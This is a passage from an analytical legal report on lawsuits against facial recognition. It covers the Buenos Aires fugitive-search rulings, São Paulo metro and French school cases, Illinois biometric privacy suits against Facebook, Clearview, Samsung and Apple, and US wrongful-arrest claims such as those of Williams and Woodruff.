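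Gallardo dismissed identity checks as an explanation because of the number of queries and who was on the list. The repeated queries about politicians, some made in the middle of the night, do need another explanation, but officials may have been snooping in identity records without using the cameras.

### An order against a system that was already off

Gallardo suspended the system on 11 April 2022 and left the city's ordinary cameras running. He kept the order secret until federal airport police with search powers had entered the ministry and the monitoring centre to copy the system's data. CELS had proposed that force because it was outside the city's control. The claimants did not have to put up money against the city's possible losses because a sworn undertaking was enough.

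To grant an interim suspension, Gallardo had to find a plausible right and danger in delay. The missing committee and impact assessment met the first requirement. Danger was harder to show because officials had told him they switched the system off in April 2020, when the pandemic made masks compulsory. Gallardo reasoned that a restart could bring back the wrongful stops of 2019, and the security minister had told him he wanted to use the system once people stopped wearing masks. Gallardo also relied on local case law that requires less evidence of danger when the case on the right is strong, much like the American "sliding scale".

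The system was off, which also helped the claimants. The city argued that a suspension would compromise public safety, and Gallardo answered that it would change nothing. The US Navy won the sonar case largely because judges accepted its predictions of disruption, but Buenos Aires had no running operation to disrupt.

The ombudsman had collected details of the wrongful stops. Police stopped a man at an underground station in May 2019 because his identity number was on a warrant for someone with a different surname. Six months later, after letters to two police forces and the records office, the warrant was still listed under his number. Police held another man for more than three hours and took his fingerprints and photograph because of someone else's armed robbery case from 2002.

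These errors probably came from the warrant records rather than from false matches. If a warrant had the wrong identity number, RENAPER would have supplied the innocent person's photograph, and the software would then have recognised that person correctly. A higher threshold would not have helped. The city blamed the database for this reason and maintained that the software had produced no false positives since September 2019. Gallardo replied that the law allowed the city to search only for people in CONARC, so it could not defend the system while disclaiming responsibility for that list.

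He ended his reasoning by predicting that the city would appeal and try again to remove him. He was removed in July 2022, and the case passed to another judge, Elena Liberatori. The evidence he had ordered remained in the case file.

### What the search engine contained

Liberatori ruled on 7 September 2022, in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2022), and relied heavily on the airport police's examination of the copied data. This examination is better evidence than the RENAPER list because the data came from the facial recognition system itself. The findings contradicted much of what officials had told Gallardo at the monitoring centre.

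| What officials said in November 2021 | What the examiners found |
|---|---|
| The system searched only for people in CONARC | At least 8,045 identity numbers in the search engine were not in the CONARC lists supplied to the court |
| Records arrived automatically, with no human discretion | Signs of manual loading, including 84 records labelled "Interpol" with photographs that bore the watermark of Peru's identity registry |
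| The process for checking data was audited | Someone had permanently deleted 356 personal records by hand, and 17 accounts had administrator rights |
| The city switched the system off in April 2020 | Continuous use until 22 March 2020, then occasional use until 12 December 2020 |

Liberatori put the number of people loaded without legal basis at 15,459, and Amnesty International repeats that total. She added the 8,045 numbers in the search engine to 7,414 in the file the city used to fetch photographs, but the same people may well appear in both. The safer figure is 8,045, about a fifth of the records in the engine.

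Even some of those could have an innocent explanation. The national justice ministry supplied two lists of the people in CONARC, one from April 2019 and one from the time of its reply. If the examiners compared the system only with those lists, a person whom a court added to CONARC and removed between the two dates would appear to have been loaded unlawfully. That would not explain the Interpol records or the deletions. Nobody can now check why the police were looking for the 356 people, because the deletions destroyed the record.

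The claimants could not have found this on their own. They had obtained some information from the city before they sued and had to file a separate lawsuit to request the rest. Without Gallardo's inquiries, they would have been arguing from the prosecutor's premise that only wanted people were in the system.

### Conditions for a restart

Liberatori held that the ministry's resolution creating the system was unconstitutional to the extent that the city had launched the system without the safeguards the law required. She annulled everything the ministry had done with the system without a verifiable court order. She also barred a restart until the legislators' committee existed and both it and the ombudsman were doing their jobs, so the ruling was a pause in the strict sense.

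On 28 April 2023, in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2023), the appeal chamber dismissed the appeals by the city, the public prosecutor, ODIA and the two residents. ODIA and the residents wanted the whole system declared unconstitutional. The judges called this request premature because the city had never run the system with its legal safeguards in place. The residents had asked how many more people would have disappeared if the dictatorship had possessed such a tool, an argument the judges found unfortunate and hypothetical. The judges also warned against courts taking over decisions that belong to elected bodies.

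CELS won part of its appeal, which added two more conditions. Before any restart, the oversight bodies must ensure that tests show whether the software affects people differently according to their personal characteristics. The city must also explain the system to residents through neighbourhood security forums and pass their comments to the ministry, which must respond.

All these conditions concern procedure, as the defects in *Bridges* did. But South Wales Police could fix its own documents and decide when to resume, while Buenos Aires depends on the legislature to set up a committee and on the ombudsman to supervise. It probably depends on its supplier too. The city told the courts that it had only licensed the software and that the developer would not reveal the source code. Examiners can test for bias without the code by running the software on photographs of known people, but they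 still need a working copy and an agreed method. In 2024 the parties still disagreed about how to audit the system.

Amnesty International found the system still off in 2026, more than five years after the last search in its logs. The court order was only one reason. The pandemic had stopped the system first, and an official told Gallardo that the city also had to put the service out to tender again because the contract had expired. The order barred the city from turning the system back on when people stopped wearing masks, as the minister had wanted.

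The order covers one system in one city and doesn't bind the national government or the provinces, where similar systems have been spreading. Amnesty International reports that the national security ministry has since bought a licence for Clearview AI's facial recognition and adopted a protocol for using the technology on recorded images. The city, meanwhile, has invested heavily in fixed and mobile cameras, drones and devices in patrol cars, and refuses to reveal where they are. Much of the equipment behind the fugitive search is still in place, so the city could restart the search quickly if it met the conditions.

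### São Paulo: advertising, the metro and the street

Brazilian law also lets associations and public defenders sue on behalf of large groups, and they have sued two operators of the São Paulo metro in this way. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4, fitted platform doors with advertising screens and cameras that estimated the age, sex and mood of passengers who looked at them. The company argued that it collected no personal data because the software analysed faces without trying to identify them.

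Idec, a consumer group, sued in August 2018, and within weeks a judge ordered the cameras off. The final judgment in 2021 barred ViaQuatro from collecting such data without passengers' consent and awarded 100,000 reais in collective damages, which an appeal court raised to 500,000 in 2023. ViaQuatro had a weak case for keeping the cameras on, because recording passengers' reactions to advertisements did not protect anyone's safety.

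The state-owned Metrô company, which runs other lines, planned a large new camera system that could recognise faces. Idec, public defenders and other groups first went to court in 2020 to obtain documents about it. In March 2022 they sued to stop the facial recognition, arguing that Metrô had not properly assessed the risks.

Later that month a judge allowed Metrô to go on installing the cameras but barred it from capturing or processing biometric data. Such an order is easier to grant than a ban on the whole project because it burdens the operator less. Compliance is also harder to check, because passengers can't tell by looking at a camera whether its software is analysing faces. It is unclear whether the ban is still in force.

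The city government planned a much bigger scheme of its own, Smart Sampa, with 20,000 cameras. In May 2023 a judge suspended the purchase, citing the risk of racial discrimination and the lack of laws on police use of facial recognition. The state's higher court lifted the suspension within days. The city signed the contract that summer and now uses the cameras to find wanted people.

The lack of legislation is a weaker ground for suspension than it may seem. Buenos Aires had ignored the safeguards in its own law, so Gallardo could cite the specific articles it had breached. Brazil's general data protection law largely leaves out public security, so the São Paulo judge had to rely on broader constitutional rights. In Europe, as Bridges showed, the absence of clear rules is itself a breach of the right to private life, but Brazilian claimants have no equally settled rule to invoke.

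### School gates in Marseille and Nice

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, in southern France, approved a trial of facial recognition gates at two secondary schools, in Marseille and Nice. The gates were to check pupils who had agreed to take part. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged the decision together with a human rights league, a teachers' union and a parents' association.

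The administrative court in Marseille annulled the region's decision on 27 February 2020, before the facial recognition trial had begun. It held that the region had no power to make the decision because schools are responsible for supervising pupils. It also held that the pupils' consent was invalid because they were under the authority of the school asking for it, and European data protection law requires consent to be freely given. Finally, the court found that the region had not shown that badge checks, with CCTV if necessary, would be inadequate.

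France's data protection authority had already told the region in October 2019 that the scheme was neither necessary nor proportionate. That opinion had probably stopped the trial in practice, and the court's ruling ensured that it would not go ahead. The ruling on consent also affects other schools, because any school that wants to scan its pupils will face the same objection.

### What a collective suit changes

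Claimants in a collective case do not have to find a victim, and the court can weigh the harm to everyone affected. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal would not add up the effects on every passer-by, but ODIA's case concerned the whole population from the start. Gallardo could therefore treat wrongful stops of other people as evidence of danger without asking whether the claimants were likely to be wrongly stopped.

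Timing also mattered, because suspending a system that is not yet in use causes its operator little disruption. The Marseille gates had not opened, Metrô was still installing its cameras, and the Buenos Aires system had been idle for more than a year. But Smart Sampa was also at an early stage, and its suspension ended almost immediately. The claim in that case concerned what the cameras might do, whereas the judges in Buenos Aires and Marseille could identify a legal requirement that the authority had already failed to meet.

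A missing assessment is easier for a judge to rule on than most other failures. Gallardo did not have to decide whether facial recognition invades privacy too much, because the city had never done the study that would have helped to answer that question. But claimants win less this way, since an authority can do the study and try again. ODIA wanted the Buenos Aires system shut down permanently, and the appeal judges refused to order this while its effects remained unmeasured.

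## Privacy statutes with damages: Illinois, Facebook and Clearview

Claimants in Europe and Latin America mostly sued public authorities, which could often fix the breach by writing better rules or finishing an assessment. In Illinois, a company that scans faces without written permission can owe money to every person it scanned. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies only to private entities, so it cannot be used against a police force, but most of the large American disputes over facial recognition are based on it. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one of them. The settlement of another barred Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces, from serving most private customers. Because both cases settled, neither shows what a judge would have ordered after a trial.

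### How the Illinois Act works

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* in 2008, when companies were trying out payment by finger scan in Chicago. Legislators worried that people can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint or a face. The Act requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data, why and for how long, and to get a written release before it starts. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data.

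The Act lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue. A claimant who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if higher, plus lawyers' fees. The judge can also grant an injunction.

In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people suing under the state's biometric privacy law need not show any harm beyond the breach itself. The case concerned an amusement park that had taken a boy's thumbprint for his season pass. The ruling removes a large obstacle to facial recognition claims, because claimants don't have to show that a false match happened or is likely. Federal courts still require a real injury, but in the Facebook case the federal appeals court that covers California accepted that making a template of someone's face without consent is a real injury.

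The Act doesn't cover photographs, and photo services argued that it therefore applied only to scans of people who were physically present. A judge rejected that argument in a suit against the photo printing company Shutterfly, because the Act protects face geometry and the software extracts it from the photograph. The claimant said he had never used Shutterfly (Fortune, 2017), so someone else had presumably uploaded his picture.

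The Act's wider exclusions cover state and local agencies, their contractors while working for them, and banks and other institutions under the federal financial privacy law. In August 2026 a federal appeals court extended an exemption to a company that supplied voice identification to a financial planning firm (Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026)). A month earlier the same court had revived a suit over face scans by an eyewear retailer, which had not shown that the exclusion for health care data covered the scans (AHLA's *Seventh Circuit Vacates Dismissal of Biometric Privacy Suit Against Eyewear Retailer* (2026)).

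### What a million people could claim

If a chain of shops put face scanners at its doors and scanned one million Illinois residents 50 times each without asking them, the damages would depend on whether a court counted people or scans.

| | Each scan is a separate violation | One recovery per person |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent ($1,000) | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Reckless or intentional ($5,000) | $250 billion | $5 billion |

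In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that each scan of a person's fingerprint without the required consent was a separate violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The case concerned restaurant workers who had to scan their fingerprints to see their pay slips. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The state responded by amending the Act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and that person can recover damages at most once.

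The limit applies separately to collecting data and to sharing it with each recipient. If the hypothetical chain had also sent every template to two outside firms, each customer could arguably claim three times, and the lower total would be $3 billion.

The amendment didn't specify whether it covered lawsuits already filed. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, decided that it did. The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages available, not the standard of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). The judges also read "at most" to mean that a claimant might not get even one full award, according to a commentary on Mondaq. Lawyers expect smaller settlements as a result (Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026)). The Seventh Circuit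 was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, so that court could still disagree.

The amendment also weakened the incentive to stop scanning. Under the 2023 ruling, the invented chain's bill rose every day it left the scanners on. Now scanning the same customer again adds nothing, so the bill grows only with new customers. A company that continues after being sued does risk being found reckless, which raises damages from $1,000 to $5,000 per person. But once it has scanned most of its customers, the threat of damages gives it much less reason to switch the scanners off, and claimants who want that have to ask for an injunction.

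### Did the lawsuit end Facebook's face tagging?

Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 for creating the face templates behind its tag suggestions without their written consent. According to Fortune, Facebook and Google lobbied in 2016 to change the Illinois law and failed. Facebook also failed to persuade the courts that users had suffered no real injury, and in January 2020 it agreed to pay $550 million. Judge James Donato doubted that this was enough, and the parties raised it to $650 million. He approved the deal in February 2021.

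The class (everyone on whose behalf the case was brought) had about 6.9 million members. At $1,000 each, Facebook would have owed $6.9 billion, so it paid a little over 9% of that. Only about 1.6 million people filed claims, and the judge expected each of them to get at least $345. *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), the Seventh Circuit's ruling on a later settlement, lists smaller payments by other companies, including $100 million from Google, $92 million from TikTok and $35 million from Snap.

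The settlement also required Facebook to set face recognition to "off" for users who had not opted in, and to delete class members' templates unless they gave express consent. Facebook could still recognise everyone who agreed, so these terms were a condition on use rather than a pause.

In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, which had just renamed itself Meta, went much further and announced that it would shut the system down worldwide and delete the templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to the system.

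The lawsuit was probably one of several causes of the shutdown. It had shown that a single state's law could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and Texas had a similar statute, enforced by its attorney general. He sued Meta three months after the shutdown, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. But the Illinois settlement had already resolved the Illinois users' claims, and an opt-in system would have satisfied its terms. Illinois law also can't explain a shutdown in countries where the Act doesn't apply. The company cited public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It announced the shutdown a few weeks after the whistleblower Frances Haugen had released its internal documents, when it had good reason to drop something unpopular. The suit's clearest effect was the change from scanning by default to scanning with consent.

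Meta had not promised a court that it would stay out of facial recognition, and it kept the underlying software. In October 2024 it began testing a tool that compares faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of the celebrities they appear to show. It also began testing a way for people who have lost access to an account to prove who they are with a video selfie. Both uses are narrower than the old tagging system because they check a face against a particular person's pictures instead of trying to name every face in a photograph. Meta has also worked on facial recognition for its smart glasses, a use that would be much closer to the system it abandoned.

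Meta initially left Illinois and Texas out of the scam advertisement trial, along with Britain, the European Union and South Korea, because it lacked regulatory clearance there. This exclusion is better evidence of the Act's effect than the 2021 shutdown, because the other explanations for the shutdown would apply equally in states without a similar law, such as Ohio.

### The ACLU's settlement with Clearview

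Clearview copies photographs from public websites, turns the faces into templates and lets customers search the templates with a picture of an unknown person. The results link to the pages where the photographs appeared, so one search can reveal someone's name, friends, religion and politics. The company's early customers included private businesses that wanted to identify people recorded by their security cameras.

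After The New York Times exposed Clearview in January 2020, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the company in an Illinois state court. The ACLU's *Illinois Court Rejects Clearview's Attempt to Halt Lawsuit Against Privacy-Destroying Surveillance* lists the Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation and the Sex Workers Outreach Project among the other claimants. A stranger who can photograph the people these groups represent and search for their faces online is a physical danger to them. Clearview argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its analysis of public photographs. A judge rejected that defence in 2021 and let the case proceed.

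The two sides settled in May 2022, and the terms differ sharply by type of customer:

- Clearview may never again give private companies or individuals access to its database, anywhere in the United States, unless the Illinois Act would allow it. The Act exempts some businesses, such as banks, so the bar covers most private customers but not all.
- For five years, until May 2027, it may not sell access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police.
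- It must let Illinois residents opt out of search results.

Police forces in the other 49 states could keep buying what they had bought before, and so could federal agencies, including immigration enforcement. Hamilton records that Clearview's only customers since the settlement, if not earlier, have been federal and state agencies and their contractors.

The claimants could not have counted on winning the nationwide bar at trial. The Illinois Act protects people in Illinois, and an Illinois judge would have had difficulty using it to control a sale in Florida. The five-year bar on police sales in Illinois may also have exceeded the Act, which exempts government contractors. A defendant can agree to terms that a court could not impose, and Clearview had reason to agree because it kept its government business, ended a case that threatened its database and gave up customers it had mostly already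 lost.

Clearview had promised much of this two years earlier. In May 2020, when claimants in a separate class action asked for a preliminary injunction, the company told the court it was cancelling the accounts of all its private customers and everyone in Illinois. Clearview responded faster to that request than to any ruling in either case. But it could have reversed a voluntary promise, while breaching the 2022 order would put it in contempt of court.

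### Why victims were to be paid in shares

That class action became the second big case against Clearview. It combined suits from Illinois and New York on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. But Clearview had little money. According to a memo quoted by the trade news site Biometric Update, the company was a start-up that depended on investors and on government contracts that had dried up during the litigation. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated, attested that it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. If the class had won at trial, Clearview might well have gone bankrupt, and other creditors would have been paid before the victims.

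The parties therefore agreed in 2023 that the class would get the value of a 23% stake in the company, payable if Clearview went public or another company bought it. Until 30 September 2027, a court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the deal's approval. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this new type of deal a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a way for lawyers to get something from companies that cannot pay in cash.

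At a valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $52 million. The lawyers could take up to 39.1% of that, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles BIPA lawsuit, plaintiffs take 23% of company*, which would leave roughly $32 million. Illinois residents would each get ten portions, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If 1% of each state's population had filed claims, a Texan would have received about $4.40 and an Illinois resident about $44, compared with the Illinois Act's minimum of $1,000.

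The settlement would also pay victims more if Clearview succeeded in selling more searches of their faces. It placed no new limits on what the company could do, although some of the people involved had wanted such limits. All eight original class representatives refused to agree to it. The lead lawyers attributed this to the representatives' own attorneys, who had variously proposed settling for an injunction alone, continuing to sue until Clearview went bankrupt, or pursuing its customers. The lead lawyers found four new representatives, and a federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025.

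Two members of the class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them (Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*). The states argued that a deal that let Clearview keep using the class members' faces was inherently unfair. If there was no injunction, they wanted at least a way for anyone in the country to opt out (Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025)).

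### The Seventh Circuit rejects the deal, but not for leaving Clearview running

The Seventh Circuit set aside the approval on 13 July 2026 because nobody had represented the people who were to receive only one portion. Every representative who approved the deal belonged to one of the favoured states, and because the pot was fixed, each extra portion for Illinois left less for the rest. The judges accepted that Illinois residents probably deserved more, since their claims were stronger, but they could not tell whether a ten-to-one ratio was fair without anyone arguing for the people who would receive the smallest share.

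Hamilton also addressed the other objections so that they would not be raised again in a later appeal. His reasoning is discouraging for anyone hoping to shut a system down through a class action. He held that a settlement could be fair without an injunction. The Illinois Act could not support a nationwide order because only the Illinois residents had claims under it, and the ACLU's settlement already gave them some protection. Everyone else had a claim for unjust enrichment, which alleges that Clearview profited unfairly at their expense. Courts normally remedy that with money, and the objectors could not identify any biometric class action in which a judge had granted an injunction on that ground.

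He also rejected the complaint that the deal turned victims into shareholders. The objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated, and he left it to Congress and the state legislatures to decide whether such a business should exist. An injunction would almost certainly have required a trial, because Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business.

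That reasoning is probably right about what the lawyers could have obtained, but it depends on the ACLU having already won the easiest restrictions. The earlier settlement restricted Clearview's sales to private companies, which became a reason the later one did not have to restrict sales to police. The objection about incentives also remains. Under a share deal, an order that shrank Clearview's business would reduce the victims' own payment, so the class would be poorly placed to ask for one.

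The case went back to the trial court. If the parties try a similar deal, they will need separate representatives and lawyers for the nationwide group. The trial judge will also have to look at Clearview's finances herself and consider why all eight original representatives refused to sign. No replacement deal had become public by early December 2026. Hamilton notes that when other states passed biometric privacy laws, Clearview extended its opt-out to them or stopped doing business there, without waiting for lawsuits. Regulators in several other countries have fined the company, with mixed success in collecting.

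### Faces that stay on the phone

The Illinois Act covers companies that "collect", "capture", "possess" or otherwise obtain biometric data. Phones now process much of this data themselves, so it is unclear whether the manufacturer has obtained any.

Samsung's Gallery app scans the photographs on a phone, makes a template of each face and groups pictures of the same person. Users in Illinois alleged that they could not turn this off and that Samsung had never asked for their consent. A trial judge dismissed their case in 2024, and on 7 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*. The judges held that every verb in the Act requires some control over the data, and that supplying the software isn't the same as controlling what it produces. They compared the phone to a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a face but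 doesn't give its maker ownership of the portraits.

The comparison to a prism is imperfect, as the judges partly admitted. A prism doesn't sort an artist's drawings by sitter, and its maker can't change how it works after the sale. But the claimants had not alleged that Samsung could see, alter or use the templates, or that any template had left a phone. The court recognised that customers can't easily discover such facts before a lawsuit gives them access to a company's documents, but it still required them to make a plausible case first.

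Companies had been designing their products around this distinction for years. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises clients to create and store face data only on the user's device where feasible, with no way for the company to reach it. This improves privacy because the company has no central collection to search, sell or lose. But the software still analyses the faces of friends and passers-by in the photographs without their consent.

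Apple, by contrast, failed to end a similar case seven weeks later, because its Photos app can copy face data to Apple's servers. The app turns each face into a "faceprint" of 128 numbers to build an album of people. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple does not dispute that it gave Illinois users no notice and did not get their written consent. Apple argued that it didn't possess the faceprints because it had encrypted them and could not read them. On 30 September 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel ruled that encryption was no defence for the data Apple synchronised through its servers, since a company that can lock, move or delete data controls it.

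She did not find Apple liable. A trial would have to settle whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on people's devices, and whether a faceprint is a "scan of face geometry" at all. The 2008 wording suggests software that measures the distances between features, but current systems use neural networks whose numbers need not correspond to any particular measurement. The Samsung judges assumed that such data counted without deciding the point. If Apple won on the second question, much of modern facial recognition could fall outside the Act.

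Apple's potential damages are large enough to make a settlement likely. Techlicious puts the number of Illinois users at 6.5 million and the maximum damages at $32.5 billion, or $5,000 each. The total would be $6.5 billion at $1,000 each, and about $600 million at the amount Facebook paid per class member. Those figures predate the September ruling, which removed one of three groups of claimants, those whose claims rested only on cropped pictures of faces. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit had earlier refused to hear Apple's appeal against the certification of the class. Even if Apple loses, it could probably keep the album by asking its users for consent.

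The Ring case concerns people outside Illinois. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, introduced Familiar Faces in the United States in late 2025. Owners can label regular visitors, and the camera then announces them by name. This requires analysing everyone who comes to the door, including people who have not agreed to it. Amazon did not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which restricts private use of facial recognition.

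Opponents have sued, relying at least partly on broader state laws. In September 2026, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. According to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026), they argue that the claimants have not shown that the cameras processed their faces, and that general laws can't create biometric rights that legislators chose not to grant. If the court agrees, people in states without a biometric statute will have little recourse against a neighbour's doorbell camera. Amazon keeps the feature switched off in Illinois, although no court has ordered it to.

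## Wrongful arrest suits in the United States

The Illinois Act does not apply to police forces, so people arrested in the United States after a false match usually sue under the Constitution. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) cites the ACLU's count of at least 15 people arrested this way. Robert Williams, the first whose case became public, won $300,000 and new police rules from Detroit. No judge in the Detroit, Kentucky or Reno cases has ordered a police force to stop using the software.

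### From a false match to a constitutional claim

A false match can violate someone's constitutional rights only if an officer acts on it. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, including arrests without probable cause. Probable cause means facts that amount to more than suspicion but may fall well short of proof. A federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights.

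The claim is harder to win if the officer first obtained a warrant, because a magistrate has already accepted the evidence. In the federal courts of Michigan and Kentucky, which follow the same appeals court, a valid warrant is normally a complete defence. To overcome it, the claimant must prove that the officer made false statements in the application or left facts out of it, and did so deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, not just carelessly. The court then deletes the false statements, adds the missing facts and asks whether the corrected application would still have justified an arrest.

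Officers can also claim qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. This favours officers who use new technology, because courts have had little time to decide how the Constitution applies to it. A judge may grant immunity without deciding whether the arrest was lawful, which leaves the law unclear for the next case.

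Cities have no such immunity, but they are not automatically liable for what their officers do. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train officers can count as a policy if the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk, and claimants usually need a pattern of similar violations to prove this indifference. The first person the police wrongly arrest after a false match will therefore find it hard to hold the city liable.

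### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Detroit police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife, two young daughters and neighbours, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition had suggested him as a match for a man on the shop's security video, and a security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo lineup. The police held him for thirty hours in a dirty, overcrowded cell, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*.

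Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city in April 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, he alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time of the search and had failed to train its officers. His lawyers could quote a former Detroit police chief, James Craig, who had estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself. Such a high rate is not very surprising, because a search that lists the closest faces in an archive may return dozens of people, at most one of whom is the person on the video.

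The parties settled in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and to contribute to Williams's legal fees, without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the new police rules:

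- Police may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a match, or on a match and a lineup identification. They need other reliable evidence that connects the person to the crime.
- A match alone does not justify a photo lineup. When police do hold one, they may not use the photograph that the search returned, and the witness must have seen the suspect in person. The witness looks at one photograph at a time and may not learn that police used facial recognition.
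- Analysts must record the quality of the image they searched with and how many other photographs of the matched person were in the database. If the software picked one photograph of someone and passed over four others, the match is probably wrong. Prosecutors receive these records whenever they file charges.
- Police had to review the cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a match. They had to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

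The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) adds that two supervisors must approve each warrant request and that the police must train all officers in the new rules. The police manual attached to the settlement bans live facial recognition and allows searches only with still images, and only in investigations of violent crime or serious home invasion. Under these rules, Detroit police could not use facial recognition to find a man who stole watches from a shop. The city had adopted some of these limits in 2019, before Williams sued.

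The settlement lets Detroit keep running facial recognition searches under certain conditions. It is stronger than an ordinary police policy because for four years, until June 2028, either side can ask the court to enforce it and the city may not weaken the protections it added after Williams sued. Compliance is harder to check. The review of past cases was due by about the end of 2024, but the agreement doesn't require the city to publish the results or file them with the court. Outsiders are likely to learn of a breach mainly when police charge someone and the defence lawyer obtains the search records.

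In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems and found that successes were often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a change is promised, treating its implementation as a separate stage. Campaigners in Detroit have a fixed deadline, because after June 2028 the city can ask its police board to approve weaker rules.

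### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, while Williams's suit was still in progress. A man had reported a carjacking that seemed to involve a woman he had spent the evening with. Police ran a facial recognition search on an image of a woman from petrol station video, which produced 73 candidates. An analyst chose Woodruff from these, and a second analyst and a manager agreed. The man then picked her from six photographs.

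Woodruff was eight months pregnant, unlike the woman on the video. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer who had requested the warrant, realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff. But a superior told Oliver to question Woodruff anyway, and Oliver could not reach a prosecutor to withdraw the warrant. Woodruff left custody that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The criminal case against her ended in March.

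Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver in August 2025. In her *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025), she called the arrest troubling but found no evidence that Oliver had lied or been reckless. When Oliver applied for the warrant, she did not know Woodruff was pregnant. She had a record that mentioned a tattoo on Woodruff's arm, which did not appear on the video, but Levy thought that leaving this out was at most negligent. Woodruff's lawyers argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy replied that an officer who knows of no evidence of innocence has no duty to look for it. Because she found no violation of Woodruff's rights, she did not have to rely on qualified immunity.

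The victim's identification was crucial because it looked like independent evidence. The ACLU argued in a brief that the facial recognition search might have tainted it. The software had picked Woodruff because she resembled the suspect, so an honest witness who saw her photograph among five others was likely to choose her too. Judge Levy found the ACLU's points about the technology's unreliability compelling, but she did not rule on the tainting argument because Woodruff's lawyers told her they were not adopting it. Another claimant can still raise it.

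Woodruff's lawyers may have missed a second argument. The day before the lineup, police showed a picture of the female suspect to the man they had caught driving the stolen car, and he identified her as a Facebook friend called Trinidad. The lawyers did not include this in the three omissions they complained about.

Detroit's 2024 rules would probably have prevented Woodruff's arrest, because they require evidence beyond a match and a lineup, and police had nothing else. The ban on reusing the photograph from the search would not have helped, because the lineup used a different picture, an eight-year-old mug shot. The requirement for other evidence is therefore the most valuable part of the settlement.

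### A match with nothing to support it

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police in Florence had arrested Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also refused qualified immunity to the detective, Ryan Kilmer, at this stage.

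A judge considering a request to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not find that Kilmer broke the law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still win if he proves that he had other evidence or told the magistrate enough. The ruling does not bind other judges, though lawyers elsewhere will no doubt cite it.

Meredith thought there was good reason to believe that the magistrate would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio. Oliver, by contrast, could cite a victim who had picked Woodruff's photograph. The Kentucky ruling may therefore do little for people like Williams and Woodruff, whom police arrested after a match and a lineup.

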